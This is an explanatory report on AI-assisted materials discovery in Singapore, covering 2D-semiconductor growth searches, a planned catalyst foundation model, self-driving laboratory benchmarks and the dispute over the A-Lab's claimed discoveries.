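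People can sometimes take over from the software successfully. *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* describes a case with four growth settings. After the automated search, the researchers found that the settings acted almost independently, except for temperature and oxygen, whose effects depended on each other. They then tuned the settings by hand, first one at a time and then temperature and oxygen together, and reduced the disorder in the film further than the robot had. This is a reason for the Foundry to publish simple rules as well as models.

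None of these searches judged its results by whether they produced a working transistor. Branching, which can be useful in a catalyst, is undesirable in a transistor channel. *Closing the Loop in Epitaxy with Machine Learning* (2026), a paper on tiny lasers for chips, comes closer to what a factory needs. The software tuned seven settings for the lasers' vapour growth and shape, and one goal was to make supposedly identical lasers behave alike. Eight growth runs gave 72 new data points, and both uniformity and performance improved. Although the lasers were not made from two-dimensional semiconductors, the same approach would work for transistors if the Foundry could make and test enough of them.

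### Finding the defects

Growers also need to know which defects they have made. *Context-Aware Deep Learning for Defect Classification in Atomic-Resolution STEM* (Dan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that helps by identifying single atoms and gaps in microscope images. Researchers at the National University of Singapore and the research agency A*STAR worked on the model with colleagues elsewhere.

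The microscope scans a sheet with a fine beam of electrons, and heavier atoms look brighter. Brightness alone doesn't always identify a material, because two quite different ones, tungsten telluride and niobium selenide, look nearly identical in simulations at one beam energy. So along with each image, the team gave its model the sheet's formula, the added element, the beam energy and the detector type. It trained the model on about 55 million simulated patches covering 96 combinations of sheet and added element. The model classified over 98% of simulated patches correctly and nearly matched human experts on real images.

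The team left out combinations in which the added element and the sheet's own metal are in the same row of the periodic table, because the two look too similar. As a result, the model cannot yet check one of the additions that chipmakers would care about, niobium in molybdenum disulfide, which is a common way to make that semiconductor carry positive charges.

Atomic images also cover very little area. *Defect complexes in CrSBr revealed through electron microscopy and deep learning* (2025) reports missing atoms and small groups of defects in a layered magnetic semiconductor, a candidate for spintronics. Its 13 images cover 832 square nanometres, less than half the area of a single 28 by 75 nm channel. The Foundry's optical methods are much faster, but each reading averages over a spot roughly a micrometre wide. The team will probably need both, using microscope images of a few samples to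 interpret the optical readings.

### ATLANT 3D's technique and its two agreements

ATLANT 3D calls its small-area version of atomic layer deposition "direct atomic layer processing". AcademicJobs' *Revolutionary Partnership Ushers in AI-Driven Materials Innovation at NUS* likens it to 3D printing, because the machine adds material only at chosen spots instead of coating the whole wafer.

ATLANT 3D describes the April agreement more cautiously than the National University of Singapore, saying only that the parties have an "intention to deploy" the machine at CREATE. Both list chip packaging and photonics among its uses and say that researchers from other participating programmes would have access. Novoselov said the machine could make "device-relevant structures" as well as new combinations of materials. Making such structures would help researchers get from a good film to a good transistor.

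On 24 June, eight days after the eight projects launched, ATLANT 3D (2026) announced a second memorandum, with A*STAR's materials institute and a national 3D-printing body that A*STAR hosts. The partners plan an Advanced Materials Development Hub, or "A-HUB", for chip packaging, silicon photonics and semiconductor manufacturing. The company's chief executive, Maksym Plakhotnyuk, said it would be the world's first high-throughput foundry of its kind. Loh Xian Jun, who heads the A*STAR institute, spoke more modestly of speeding up work on thin films. The partners gave no budget, number of machines or opening date, and did not explain how the hub would relate to the one at CREATE. The company has also promoted the idea through a sponsored talk by Plakhotnyuk, "The Autonomous Materials Foundry", which AI4X lists in the slot just before Tan launched the programme.

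ATLANT 3D's technique may have trouble with two-dimensional semiconductors, the materials that attract the most interest. imec's *The Si-based logic scaling roadmap* explains that atomic layer deposition relies on dangling bonds to hold the first layer, and these materials have almost none. The technique builds on the same chemistry, so it will probably face the same obstacle when it deposits an insulator on molybdenum disulfide. Metal oxides for catalysts should be easier to deposit.

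### From one good transistor to billions

Industry is well ahead of the Foundry on this part of the problem. In the week of the Singapore launch, the Belgian research centre imec presented both types of two-dimensional transistor on 300 mm wafers, the standard size in advanced factories. Its partners were TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, and ASML, which makes chip-printing machines. According to Semiconductor Today (2026), these were the first such transistors with gates 50 nm apart. Tom's Hardware's *imec, ASML and TSMC build complementary 2D material transistors at 50nm pitch* reports channels 28 nm long and 94% of devices working.

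A 94% yield is excellent for a research line. But if failures are random, a circuit of ten such transistors works 54% of the time, and one of 100 works 0.2% of the time. A chip with a billion transistors and no spares has a 90% chance of working only if no more than about one transistor in ten billion fails. A laboratory that makes a few hundred devices cannot measure a failure rate that low.

The electrical contacts are another obstacle, and a laboratory can easily overlook it. The resistance of a channel is

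*R* = *L* / (*e* *n* μ *W*)

where *L* and *W* are its length and width, *n* is the number of free electrons per unit area and μ is the mobility. Take 10¹³ electrons per square centimetre and a mobility of 50 cm²/V·s. A channel 28 nm long and 1 micrometre wide then has a resistance of 350 ohms. Suppose each of the two contacts adds 500 ohms, for a total of 1,350. Doubling the mobility cuts the total by 13%, while halving the contact resistance cuts it by 37%. In a laboratory device with a channel 10 micrometres long, the same contacts would make up less than 1% of the total, so almost nobody would notice them.

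The Foundry's robots could therefore find a recipe that doubles the mobility but does little to improve a modern chip. Contacts are difficult because an energy barrier tends to form where a metal meets an atom-thin sheet. Laboratories often get round this with large contacts, which are too big for a modern chip. Tom's Hardware's *Intel shows 300 mm fab compatible integration of 2D transistor contacts* describes one solution, in which Intel and imec cover the sheet with oxides and then etch narrow openings for the metal. The oxides protect the channel, which contamination or rough handling easily ruins.

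The wiring on a finished chip tolerates only about 400 °C. Many of the gases used for growth break up at 250 to 300 °C, so manufacturers could grow the sheet directly on the chip, but its grains would usually be small. They could instead grow a better sheet on hot sapphire and transfer it to the chip, but transfer is still too slow for mass production and can tear or contaminate the sheet. If the Foundry found a recipe for large, aligned grains below 400 °C, manufacturers could skip the transfer. This may be the most valuable contribution it could make to electronics, and its robots should be well suited to the search.

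### Judging success without a target

The universities have set no numerical targets for semiconductors, so almost any new recipe for a two-dimensional or topological material could count as a success. By contrast, a hydrogen catalyst that fails after 3,000 hours has clearly missed its target. The project could have set a target for a well-studied semiconductor such as molybdenum disulfide, although vague goals are normal at the start of research and a single figure would make little sense for all the materials that "beyond-silicon" covers.

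Trakarnvanich and colleagues, some of whom work at the same university, have proposed a strict test called "2D supremacy". To pass, 2D transistors must match or beat the best silicon transistors on at least three of five measures, when both have gates of the same length, under 10 nm. The measures are on-state current, subthreshold swing, drain-induced barrier lowering, contact resistance, and variation between devices, which would require a sample of about 100 or more to measure. No published device had passed by May 2026, and imec's 28 nm channels are too long to qualify.

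That would be an unfair test for a S$10 million materials project, because passing it depends mostly on transistor engineering. One fairer target would be a sheet with an average mobility of 100 cm²/V·s across a 15 cm wafer, grown below 400 °C without a transfer, using a recipe that a second laboratory can repeat. Researchers growing sheets on hot sapphire have already reached that mobility, so the advance would be the low temperature and the repeatability.

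## How does the Singapore and Imperial catalyst project work, and is it about hydrogen?

The catalyst project of A*STAR and Imperial College London is not about making hydrogen, since its stated targets are fuels from carbon dioxide and specialty chemicals from glycerol. Unlike the Materials Data Foundry, the team plans to start by training an AI model of surfaces, then use it to decide which catalysts are worth making.

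The grant is worth S$10 million over five years, according to Johns, in *Imperial secures two major Singapore grants to drive AI innovation*. The co-leads are Aron Walsh, a materials scientist at Imperial, Mimi Hii, a chemist at both Imperial and A*STAR, and Yew-Soon Ong, A*STAR's chief AI scientist. The money will go towards computing, equipment for screening many catalysts quickly, and exchanges between London and Singapore. The team expects to deliver a cloud platform that researchers anywhere can use. (Imperial says its Singapore hub hosts the project, while the National Research Foundation's list names A*STAR as the host.)

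### Where hydrogen comes in

Hydrogen is still part of the chemistry, mostly as an ingredient. Neither organisation names the fuel it has in mind, but methanol is a common choice:

CO₂ + 3 H₂ → CH₃OH + H₂O

Making a kilogram of methanol takes about 0.19 kg of hydrogen, which would cost about US$0.91 at the price of US$4.83 per kilogram in the earlier electrolyser example. A better methanol catalyst would therefore increase demand for clean hydrogen without making it cheaper to produce.

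The other main route uses electricity to convert carbon dioxide in water, which supplies the hydrogen atoms. Here hydrogen gas is an unwanted by-product that wastes electricity. *Insights into CO dimerization at electrified Cu interfaces* (Sahoo, Maraschin and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which flat copper surfaces at first made almost nothing but hydrogen. They made larger carbon products in quantity only after repeated voltage sweeps had rearranged the copper.

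A good model of surfaces could later be adapted to hydrogen catalysts. *Optimizing Cross-Domain Transfer for Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2025), for example, tests one model on reactions that produce hydrogen, produce oxygen or convert carbon dioxide.

### Why a catalyst should bind neither too strongly nor too weakly

A molecule has to stick to a solid catalyst before it can react there. Chemists call this adsorption, and they measure its strength by the adsorption energy:

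*E*(adsorption) = *E*(surface with molecule) − *E*(surface) − *E*(molecule)

Suppose density functional theory gives −250.9, −236.0 and −14.1 eV for the three terms. The adsorption energy is then −0.8 eV, and the minus sign means the molecule sticks. This energy is a small difference between large numbers, so modest errors in the terms matter unless they cancel.

According to the Sabatier principle, the best catalysts bind molecules with intermediate strength. If the surface binds them too weakly, they leave before they react, and if it binds them too strongly, they stay and block it. *Assessing the Transferability of General-Purpose Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials for Heterogeneous Catalysis* (Peuch, Whiteside and colleagues, 2026) uses this principle to explain why adsorption energies matter.

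An invented reaction with two steps shows how sharp this effect can be. First the molecule reacts, and stronger binding lowers that barrier. Then the product leaves, and stronger binding raises that barrier. If the binding strength is *B*, let the two barriers be 1.2 − 0.5*B* and *B*, all in eV. The step with the higher barrier sets the pace, here at 500 K (227 °C):

| Binding strength | Barrier to reacting | Barrier to leaving | Speed compared with the best |
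|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 | about 1/100 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | about 1/11,000 |

The example also shows how accurate a model has to be. *Systematic Fine-Tuning of MACE Interatomic Potentials for Catalysis* (2026) treats errors of up to 0.2 eV in adsorption energies as acceptable. If a model put the best surface in the table at 1.0 instead of 0.8, that surface would look 100 times slower than it is. As with reaction barriers, predictions with errors this large can rule out poor candidates but can't reliably rank the good ones.

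### Rotated molecules and sparse networks

The team calls its planned model the Surface Science Foundation Model. The National Research Foundation says the model will learn from "an estimated two million or more" computational and experimental data points on how atoms behave on surfaces. Its design uses a method called Equivariant Sparse Structure Learning. The Foundation describes this method in only one sentence, but the two ideas in its name are well established.

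Equivariance concerns how a system's properties change when the whole system rotates. Suppose a carbon monoxide molecule sits in empty space, with the carbon atom at the origin and the oxygen atom to its right, on the *x* axis. If the bond is slightly stretched, a force pulls the oxygen back, say (−2, 0, 0) eV per ångström. If the molecule then makes a quarter turn, so that the oxygen lies on the *y* axis, the energy stays the same and the force turns with the molecule to (0, −2, 0).

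An ordinary neural network receives a new set of coordinates after the turn and has to learn the second answer separately. An equivariant network has the rule built into its arithmetic. For any arrangement **x** and any rotation *R*,

*E*(*R***x**) = *E*(**x**) and **F**(*R***x**) = *R***F**(**x**)

One training example then covers every orientation, so the model needs less data. On a catalyst, the rule applies only if the surface turns together with the molecule. If the molecule alone tips over so that its oxygen end touches the metal, the model should predict a different energy.

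Equivariance is useful but neither new nor essential. Kempen, Cheula and Andersen (2025) tested 80 existing models in *How accurate are foundational machine learning interatomic potentials for heterogeneous catalysis?*, and most of those models have equivariance built in. The Orb models do not, although their training pushes them towards the same behaviour, and they were still among the best. In tests by Peuch and colleagues, an Orb model ranked fifth of 18 for accuracy and was the fastest.

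Sparse learning reduces the amount of calculation. A network layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, the numbers that training adjusts. If 90% of them are zero, the layer needs only 100,000 multiplications. A common way to get there is to add a penalty to the training error,

λ(|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + …)

which pushes weights that contribute little to exactly zero. The saving in time is often smaller than the saving in arithmetic, because AI chips are built to multiply full tables of numbers and may not skip scattered zeros.

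The Foundation doesn't say whether the weights, the connections between atoms, or something else will be sparse. *Robust and Interpretable Adaptation of Equivariant Materials Foundation Models via Sparsity-promoting Fine-tuning* (2026) also combines the two ideas, using sparsity to adapt existing equivariant models.

### Working backwards from the reaction

The project's full title begins "Overcoming the Terascale Design Challenge", which presumably refers to about a trillion possibilities. For example, choosing four metals out of 40 gives 91,390 combinations, and mixing each in steps of 5% gives 969 recipes per combination, or about 89 million alloys. If each alloy has 20 kinds of surface, each with 20 places where any of 30 molecules or fragments can attach, there are about a trillion adsorption energies. At a thousandth of a second each, one chip would need about 32 years to calculate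 them all.

Two million data points would cover about one in 500,000 of these, so the model has to generalise, and the team needs a way to avoid checking every one. It uses inverse design, which starts from the desired result and looks for a material that produces it. In the invented reaction above, the software would look for surfaces with a binding strength near 0.8 eV. It would propose a surface, predict its binding strength, and use that prediction to make a better proposal.

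The Foundation says software agents will coordinate this search using several methods, including Bayesian optimisation and reinforcement learning. The Materials Data Foundry is also likely to use Bayesian optimisation. In reinforcement learning, software learns by trial and error which choices earn a high reward. The search is meant to weigh several criteria at once, because a surface with ideal binding is no use if it dissolves, costs too much or rearranges itself during the reaction.

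As in the search for recipes, the top-ranked candidates will tend to include some that the model overestimates, so the team will have to recalculate the best ones with density functional theory and then make some of them. Imperial says that the model will also predict "synthesis conditions", but doesn't explain how. Adsorption energies contain no information about furnace temperatures, so those predictions would have to come from experimental data.

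### What is already open to everyone

Researchers already have several large, free datasets of surfaces. The Open Catalyst project began with *The Open Catalyst 2020 (OC20) Dataset and Community Challenges* (Zitnick and Ulissi, 2020), which covers molecules on surfaces without any liquid. *The Open Catalyst 2022 (OC22) Dataset and Challenges for Oxide Electrocatalysts* (2022) added oxides. Sahoo and colleagues added liquids and dissolved ions in Open Catalyst 2025. Meta's *UMA* (2025) introduced a set with several molecules on each surface. *SoLiD26* (2026), like Open Catalyst 2025, focuses on solids in contact with liquids.

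| Dataset | Contents | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Open Catalyst 2020 | Molecules on surfaces, no liquid | 1.28 million relaxations, about 265 million calculations |
| Open Catalyst 2022 | Oxide surfaces | 9.9 million calculations |
| Open Catalyst 2025 | Surfaces in liquids, 88 elements | 1.5 million systems, 7.8 million calculations |
| UMA's multi-molecule set | Several molecules per surface | 22 million structures |
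| SoLiD26 | Mostly solid–liquid boundaries, 15 elements | 15.4 million structures |
| Surface Science Foundation Model (planned) | Surfaces, calculated and measured | 2 million or more data points |

Whether two million data points is a lot depends on what counts as one. A data point could be a single calculation or the result of a full relaxation, in which the software moves the atoms step by step until they settle, with a new calculation at each step. The Singapore dataset would be larger than Open Catalyst 2020 if each data point is a full relaxation, but less than 1% of its size if each is a single calculation.

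Open Catalyst 2025 has a Singapore connection of its own. Nitish Govindarajan of Nanyang Technological University helped to lead the work and presented it at the June conference, two days after the launch of the eight projects. The team trained several models on the data, with these average errors in energy, in eV:

| Model | Adjustable weights | Familiar liquids and ions | New liquids | New liquids and ions |
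|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, forces predicted separately | 6.3 million | 0.138 | 0.351 | 0.389 |
| Small, forces derived from the energy | 6.3 million | 0.105 | 0.175 | 0.186 |
| Medium, forces predicted separately | 50.7 million | 0.060 | 0.238 | 0.264 |

The medium model was best under familiar conditions, but a model an eighth of its size did better with new liquids, probably because the smaller model's predicted forces always match the slope of its predicted energy, as they do in nature. This result is encouraging for the Singapore and Imperial team, which is also relying on built-in physics to get more from a smaller model.

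Sahoo and colleagues also used the small energy-based model to study how two carbon monoxide molecules join on copper in water, an important step in making fuels. The energy barrier was 0.64 eV on a flat surface and 0.57 eV on a stepped one. The energy of the product differed more, at 0.375 eV above the starting point on the flat surface and only 0.088 eV on the stepped one. Calculations on flat copper have long failed to explain why real copper makes products with two or more carbon atoms, and steps on its surface may be the reason. Each simulation took 12 days on one chip, about a million times faster than with density functional theory.

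### What a new model could add

General-purpose models already do well on one reaction close to the project's aims. Peuch and colleagues found that the best model's energy barriers for turning carbon dioxide into methanol on copper were within 0.045 eV of density functional theory on average. The models had more difficulty with adsorption. The average error of the 18 models ranged from 28 to 48% across four sets of tests that depend on it, although the best models stayed below 10%. Only nine models correctly ranked carbon monoxide's preferred binding sites on copper and platinum.

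The training data caused some of the errors. Large databases apply a correction to certain metals when oxygen is present, and calculations with the correction aren't compatible with those without it. Models trained on both kinds did worse when molecules containing oxygen approached nickel, cobalt, molybdenum or tungsten. This could affect the Singapore and Imperial project, because carbon dioxide and glycerol both contain oxygen, and nickel and cobalt are cheap candidates for catalysts. The team also plans to combine calculations with measurements, which will make consistency even harder to achieve.

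One remedy is to give a model separate outputs for different kinds of data but have them share most of what it learns. *Cross Learning between Electronic Structure Theories* (2025) reports that, in a test of 24 systems, a model trained across several kinds of calculation was 68% better on adsorption energies than the model it was built from.

Glycerol is a better opportunity for the team than carbon dioxide. It has three carbon atoms, while the molecules in Open Catalyst 2020 have at most two. It also has eight hydrogen atoms, and removing different combinations of them gives up to 256 versions of the molecule, before any carbon bond breaks. Each version can sit on the catalyst's surface in many ways, so a fast model would save more time on glycerol than on a small molecule like carbon dioxide.

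The team may not need a very general model for this. Kempen and colleagues found that models built for one task, which need little computing power, could match the accuracy of the best general ones, and that many general models failed badly on magnetic materials. *Systematic Fine-Tuning of MACE Interatomic Potentials for Catalysis* describes an approach between these two, in which researchers trained an existing model further and used it to screen 90,781 adsorption energies on two-metal alloys. The average error was 0.15 eV in a check of 2,115 configurations. The Singapore and Imperial model should be able to achieve a lower error, since the method is already public.

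### Can both 500-fold and fivefold be right?

Imperial promises a "500-fold acceleration in the computational screening" of catalyst compositions. The National Research Foundation says the project aims to cut the time and cost of identifying promising candidates at least fivefold. These figures can both be true if screening is only part of the work.

Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to predict the benefit of speeding up one part of a program, shows how. If a fraction *p* of the original time becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job speeds up by

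1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*)

Suppose that finding a candidate takes 100 days, 80 of them for screening. A 500-fold acceleration reduces the 80 days to about four hours. The other 20 days remain, so the whole job takes 20.16 days and is almost exactly five times as fast. With other shares, the result changes a great deal:

| Share of original time spent on screening | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 |
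| 80% | 5.0 |
| 90% | 9.8 |
| 95% | 19.3 |

The two promises are therefore consistent if screening took about 80% of the original time. That share is an inference, as neither organisation has published one or linked its figure to the other's. The Foundation's figure may just be a cautious minimum.

If the 80% figure is roughly right, the last part of the 500-fold gain adds very little, since screening 50 times faster would already make the whole job 4.6 times as fast. The team would then gain far more by shortening the other 20 days, for instance by automating data preparation or the checks on the best candidates. Cutting those 20 days to 10 would almost double the overall speed-up, to 9.8 times.

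Imperial doesn't name the "conventional methods" it compares the new platform with, so the baseline for the claimed 500-fold speed-up is unclear. Existing models already run a single simulation far more than 500 times faster than density functional theory, so the figure would be no advance if that were the baseline. It makes more sense as a target for the entire screening phase, including checks. If the team still had to run density functional theory on one candidate in 500, those checks alone would limit the speed-up to 500 times, however fast the model was.

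Neither figure covers the whole development of a catalyst, and Johns says this about the 500-fold claim. If identifying a candidate takes two years out of ten, doing it five times faster cuts the total to 8.4 years, because making, testing and scaling up the catalyst would take as long as before.

### The porous materials of Nanyang and Kyoto

Nanyang Technological University and Kyoto University's project is even further from hydrogen production. Electrolysers are only part of its motivation, and its three goals are the flow batteries, conductive interfaces and sensors mentioned earlier. The team wants to use metal–organic frameworks to control what crosses the boundaries between materials. These frameworks are crystals in which organic molecules link metal atoms into a scaffold full of regular pores. Changing the linking molecules changes the size and chemistry of the pores, which determine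 which ions or molecules can pass through. Susumu Kitagawa of Kyoto, a pioneer of these materials, shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, which is the subject of iCeMS's *Chemistry of Space* (2025).

The platform, called MOITAI, works like a self-driving laboratory, so its method is closer to the Materials Data Foundry's than to the catalyst project's. It also uses physics-informed neural networks, which are trained to fit the data and penalised for breaking a known equation, such as the one for how ions spread. Mitsubishi supports the work, and the team can use powerful X-ray sources in Japan to watch structures change. Kyoto University reports that its porous-materials laboratory at A*STAR is taking part and that the joint research begins in the 2026 fiscal year.

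## How much have self-driving laboratories sped up discovery so far?

Imperial's 500-fold speed-up and the National Research Foundation's fivefold speed-up are forecasts, but self-driving laboratories have existed for almost a decade, and some researchers have measured the gains. In a typical published test, software that chose the experiments needed about a sixth as many as a simpler method. Claimed gains in samples per day are often far larger, and there is much less evidence that usable products arrive sooner.

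### Samples, experiments and days

A laboratory can make more samples a day, need fewer experiments to reach a goal, or deliver a finished product earlier, and one of these doesn't guarantee the others. Suppose a chemist makes three catalyst samples a day and picks the recipes at random. If it takes 120 tries to find a good recipe, the search lasts 40 days. Software that finds an equally good recipe in 20 tries has an acceleration factor of

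120 / 20 = 6

The acceleration factor measures the saving in experiments, not time. A robot that makes 75 samples a day has 25 times the throughput of a chemist who makes three, but its acceleration factor is 1 if it picks recipes at random.

It is tempting to multiply the two numbers and expect a 150-fold gain. But the software has to see some results before it can choose the next samples, and a robot that processes 75 at once gives it nothing to learn from until the whole batch is finished. Suppose every batch takes a full day, however small it is, and the software needs four batches of five:

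| Who makes the samples | How they choose recipes | Samples | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemist | At random | 120 | 40 |
| Chemist | Guided by software | 20 | 7 |
| Robot | At random | 120 | 2 |
| Robot | Guided by software, in four batches | 20 | 4 |

In this example, the robot finishes sooner by picking at random, although it uses six times as much material. Guided search helps most when each experiment is slow or expensive.

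The catalyst must then be tested for durability. The Materials Data Foundry's target of 10,000 hours adds 417 days, bringing the total to 457 days for the chemist who picks at random and 419 for the fastest robot. A search that is 20 times as fast therefore cuts the total time by only 8%, because durability testing takes up most of it.

### What the benchmarks show

Researchers at Boston University have collected the published comparisons. Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking self-driving labs*, examined 111 studies of self-driving laboratories and found that only 40% tried to measure the benefit. They list 33 acceleration factors, which differ a great deal by type of test:

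| Type of test | Factors | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New physical experiments | 7 | 2.5 | 18 | 56 |
| Replays of finished experiments | 19 | 1.3 | 5 | 100 |
| Simulations | 7 | 1.3 | 7.4 | 25 |
| All | 33 | 1.3 | 6 | 100 |

In a replay, the software searches a table of old results, or a model fitted to them, as if it were running the experiments. This avoids the cost of new experiments, and the researchers know the best answer in advance, but the software can't try anything the data doesn't cover. The factor of 100 comes from a replay on a model of palladium films, in which guided search took 100 simulated steps to reach a result that took random search 10,000.

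The physical experiments have the highest median, but their two largest factors depend heavily on how the speedup is measured. The factor of 56 comes from Gongora and colleagues, who looked for the toughest version of a structure called a crossed barrel. They tested a grid of 600 designs three times each, for a total of 1,800 experiments. Guided search matched the best design on the grid in about 100 experiments, which is 18 times fewer. The factor is 56 if the goal is instead the best performance that guided search reached within a time limit.

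Bateni and colleagues' factor of 37.5 is harder to defend. They were trying to make quantum dots, tiny semiconductor crystals, give off more light. They first made 150 samples spread across the possible recipes, and guided search then beat the best of these in four rounds. Dividing 150 by four gives 37.5. But the software had learned from those 150 samples, so it used more than 150 experiments to do slightly better than the best of them. A search with no prior data would have been a fairer test.

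Adesiji and colleagues point out that researchers often also leave out the experiments done while setting up a laboratory. If the software in the catalyst example needed 40 preliminary experiments to find a sensible range of temperatures, its acceleration factor would fall from 6 to 120 / 60 = 2. A laboratory that ran many searches on similar materials could spread the preliminary experiments across them.

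### Faster than whom?

Of the 33 factors, 19 use random choice as the baseline, and their median is 5. Six use a grid or another even spread of experiments, and six compare one algorithm with another. Only two involve people. Both are 1.3, and one compares people with random search, not guided search.

Random choice is a popular baseline partly because its progress is predictable. After *n* tries, there is an even chance that the best result is among the top 1 − 0.5^(1/*n*) of all possible results. That is the top 3.4% after 20 tries and the top 0.6% after 120. A factor of 6 therefore means the software got into the top 0.6% in 20 tries. But chemists don't choose at random, and the Foundry's funders will want to know how much better the software does than a good chemist.

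The fairest test in the review compared 50 expert chemists with an algorithm. Each tried to find the conditions that gave the highest yield of an organic reaction, using a large set of completed experiments with ten variables. The chemists' yields were 15% higher over the first five experiments, but by the fifteenth the algorithm was ahead on average. Within 50 experiments it had found the best conditions, which none of the chemists did. This suggests letting experts choose the first few experiments and software the rest. However, chemists' intuition may be better or worse for materials made in furnaces than for organic reactions.

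The algorithm's advantage over people is much smaller when there is only one variable. In a simulated search for the best synthesis temperature, experts needed 13 or 14 tries and the algorithm needed 10. Adesiji and colleagues found that acceleration tends to grow with the number of variables, which is encouraging for the Foundry because its recipes will have many.

### When guided search adds little

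A search can have a large acceleration factor but improve the material only slightly. The enhancement factor measures this improvement by comparing the best results of two searches after the same number of experiments. For the crossed barrels, guided search was 18 or 56 times as fast, but its best result was never more than about 1.2 times as good. Two other groups replayed the same data with different algorithms and got enhancement factors of at most 1.1 and 1.2. There was little room for improvement because even an average design was fairly tough.

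The speed-up also depends on the software. In one dataset on tough structures, three statistical models sped up the search by factors of 2, 4 and 8. In Lila Sciences' replay of its catalyst experiments, the standard rule for choosing what to test next did about as well as choosing at random.

None of the 33 published factors is below 1. Luck alone should occasionally make a guided search slower than a random one, so some disappointing results have probably gone unpublished. It is impossible to say how many, because most of the 111 studies reported no benchmark. The median of 6 is therefore a better guide to what guided search can do when it works than to what a new laboratory should expect.

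The benefit also fades in long searches. Adesiji and colleagues found that the enhancement factor usually peaks at 10 to 20 experiments per variable, which would be 60 to 120 experiments for a recipe with six variables. Random search then catches up, because the order of the experiments matters less once the laboratory has covered most of the possibilities. If the Foundry ran 500 experiments on each of 100 compounds, it would be far past the peak for each one. The extra experiments would help train a model but would add little to the search for the best recipe.

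Random measurement errors also limit the speedup. In the Boston group's simulations, they sharply increased the number of experiments needed when quality changed abruptly from one recipe to the next. Such abrupt changes are common in crystal growth, so repeating some runs may speed up the search overall. According to NC State, Abolhasani wants laboratories to report how reproducible their results are, how much material each experiment uses, and how their results compare with a baseline such as random choice.

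### The A-Lab dispute

All these benchmarks assume that a laboratory can tell when it has succeeded. This is hard for new crystals, as the field's best-known case shows. In November 2023 a team at Berkeley announced that its robotic A-Lab had made 41 novel compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. The corrected paper, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023), lowers the count to 36 of 57 and replaces "novel" in the original title with "inorganic".

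The A-Lab makes powders. Its targets were compounds that the Materials Project listed as stable or nearly so, and the team cross-checked them against Google DeepMind's predictions. For each target, a model trained on published recipes suggested up to five sets of ingredients by analogy with similar compounds, and another model suggested a temperature. Robots mixed the powders, heated them in one of four furnaces, ground up the product and measured its X-ray diffraction pattern. If software estimated that the target made up half of the product or less, the ARROWS³ algorithm proposed new ingredients.

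Chemists at Princeton and University College London then went through the X-ray patterns. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), Leeman, Liu and colleagues praised the robotics but concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They thought about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known, disordered versions of the predicted crystals. Most of the others were also known, including three that chemists had reported after DeepMind took its snapshot of the experimental database.

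An X-ray pattern can sometimes show whether a crystal is ordered. If two metals alternate regularly, the repeating unit is often larger and the pattern has extra peaks that are absent when the metals are arranged at random. But metals with similar numbers of electrons scatter X-rays almost equally, so the extra peaks may be too weak to see even in an ordered crystal.

The A-Lab's software relied on Rietveld refinement, which adjusts a model of the crystal until its calculated pattern matches the measured one. A good match doesn't prove the model is right, because another crystal, or a mixture of known ones, may match just as well. Leeman and colleagues argue that chemists should try to explain a pattern with known materials before claiming a new one, and that automated Rietveld refinement was not yet reliable enough for this.

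In a LinkedIn post, Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the Berkeley group, answered early criticism from Robert Palgrave, one of the London chemists. According to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*, Ceder conceded that a person could do a better refinement but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory can achieve.

In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explain that by "novel" they had meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They reanalysed the patterns by hand, and reviewers for the journal checked the work. The team dropped four compounds as inconclusive and a fifth because it had mistakenly been in the training data.

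The Berkeley team and its critics now agree on more than their argument suggests. The team counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success, so many of its 36 successes could be the known, disordered compounds that the critics describe. The critics still think that known compounds, or mixtures of them, explain many of the patterns better, while the team reports that in all 36 cases a satisfactory fit must include the target. The critics were largely right about discovery, and the correction withdrew the claim that made the paper famous.

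### What the A-Lab did achieve

The corrected result is still useful as a test of automated synthesis. The A-Lab tried 353 recipes, about six per target, and 30% of them produced the target. Recipes that the models had based on the literature succeeded for 30 targets. Active learning with ARROWS³ improved the yield for nine targets, including six for which the earlier recipes had produced none of the target, and so raised the number of successes to 36. The team did not run a comparison search on the same targets, so nobody can calculate an acceleration factor.

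One recipe the algorithm improved was for CaFe₂P₂O₉, a phosphate of calcium and iron. The first ingredients formed two stable intermediates, which left only 0.008 eV per atom to drive the final step. The algorithm found ingredients that reacted through a different intermediate and left 0.077 eV per atom, and the yield rose by about 70%. The recipe for Sr₂FeMoO₆ used the same principle, but here a robot applied it without human help.

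The A-Lab's failures are just as relevant to the Foundry. Seventeen targets never formed, and the team attributes 11 of those failures to slow reactions. When people reground the samples and heated them to a higher temperature, two more targets formed. Chemists do this routinely, but the A-Lab's algorithm could not add these steps. The Foundry's robots are meant to change a recipe's steps as well as its ingredients, which could help with this problem.

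Since the dispute, other researchers have used stricter definitions. Di Gianluca and colleagues, who tried to make 34 predicted compounds in Florida, counted a prediction as successful only if the ordered structure formed and no one had already reported the compound. They fitted both ordered and disordered models to the X-ray patterns. For Hf₂MoIr, a compound of hafnium, molybdenum and iridium, the predicted order would have produced a peak at 23.6°, but it was missing, so they classed the sample as disordered. Prein and colleagues also stated which of their materials chemists already knew.

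Comparing newer results with the A-Lab's original 41 out of 58 is misleading because these stricter counts make the newer results look worse. A laboratory that checks for disorder and searches the old literature will report fewer discoveries from the same samples. If the Foundry reports a success rate, readers will need to know how it defines success before comparing that rate with other laboratories' rates.

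### Singapore's 25-fold and 400-fold claims

Throughput figures count everything a laboratory makes, whether or not it is new. Singapore's biggest throughput claims are for MARVEL-AI, a S$150 million materials platform that A*STAR leads and the government announced on 27 October 2026. *Singapore invests S$150 million in AI-driven materials discovery* (Cher, 2026) reports that in one case the platform could produce 75 polymer samples in 24 hours, about 25 times as many as human researchers. The platform can also screen and test up to 470 different alloys a day, more than 400 times the usual number.

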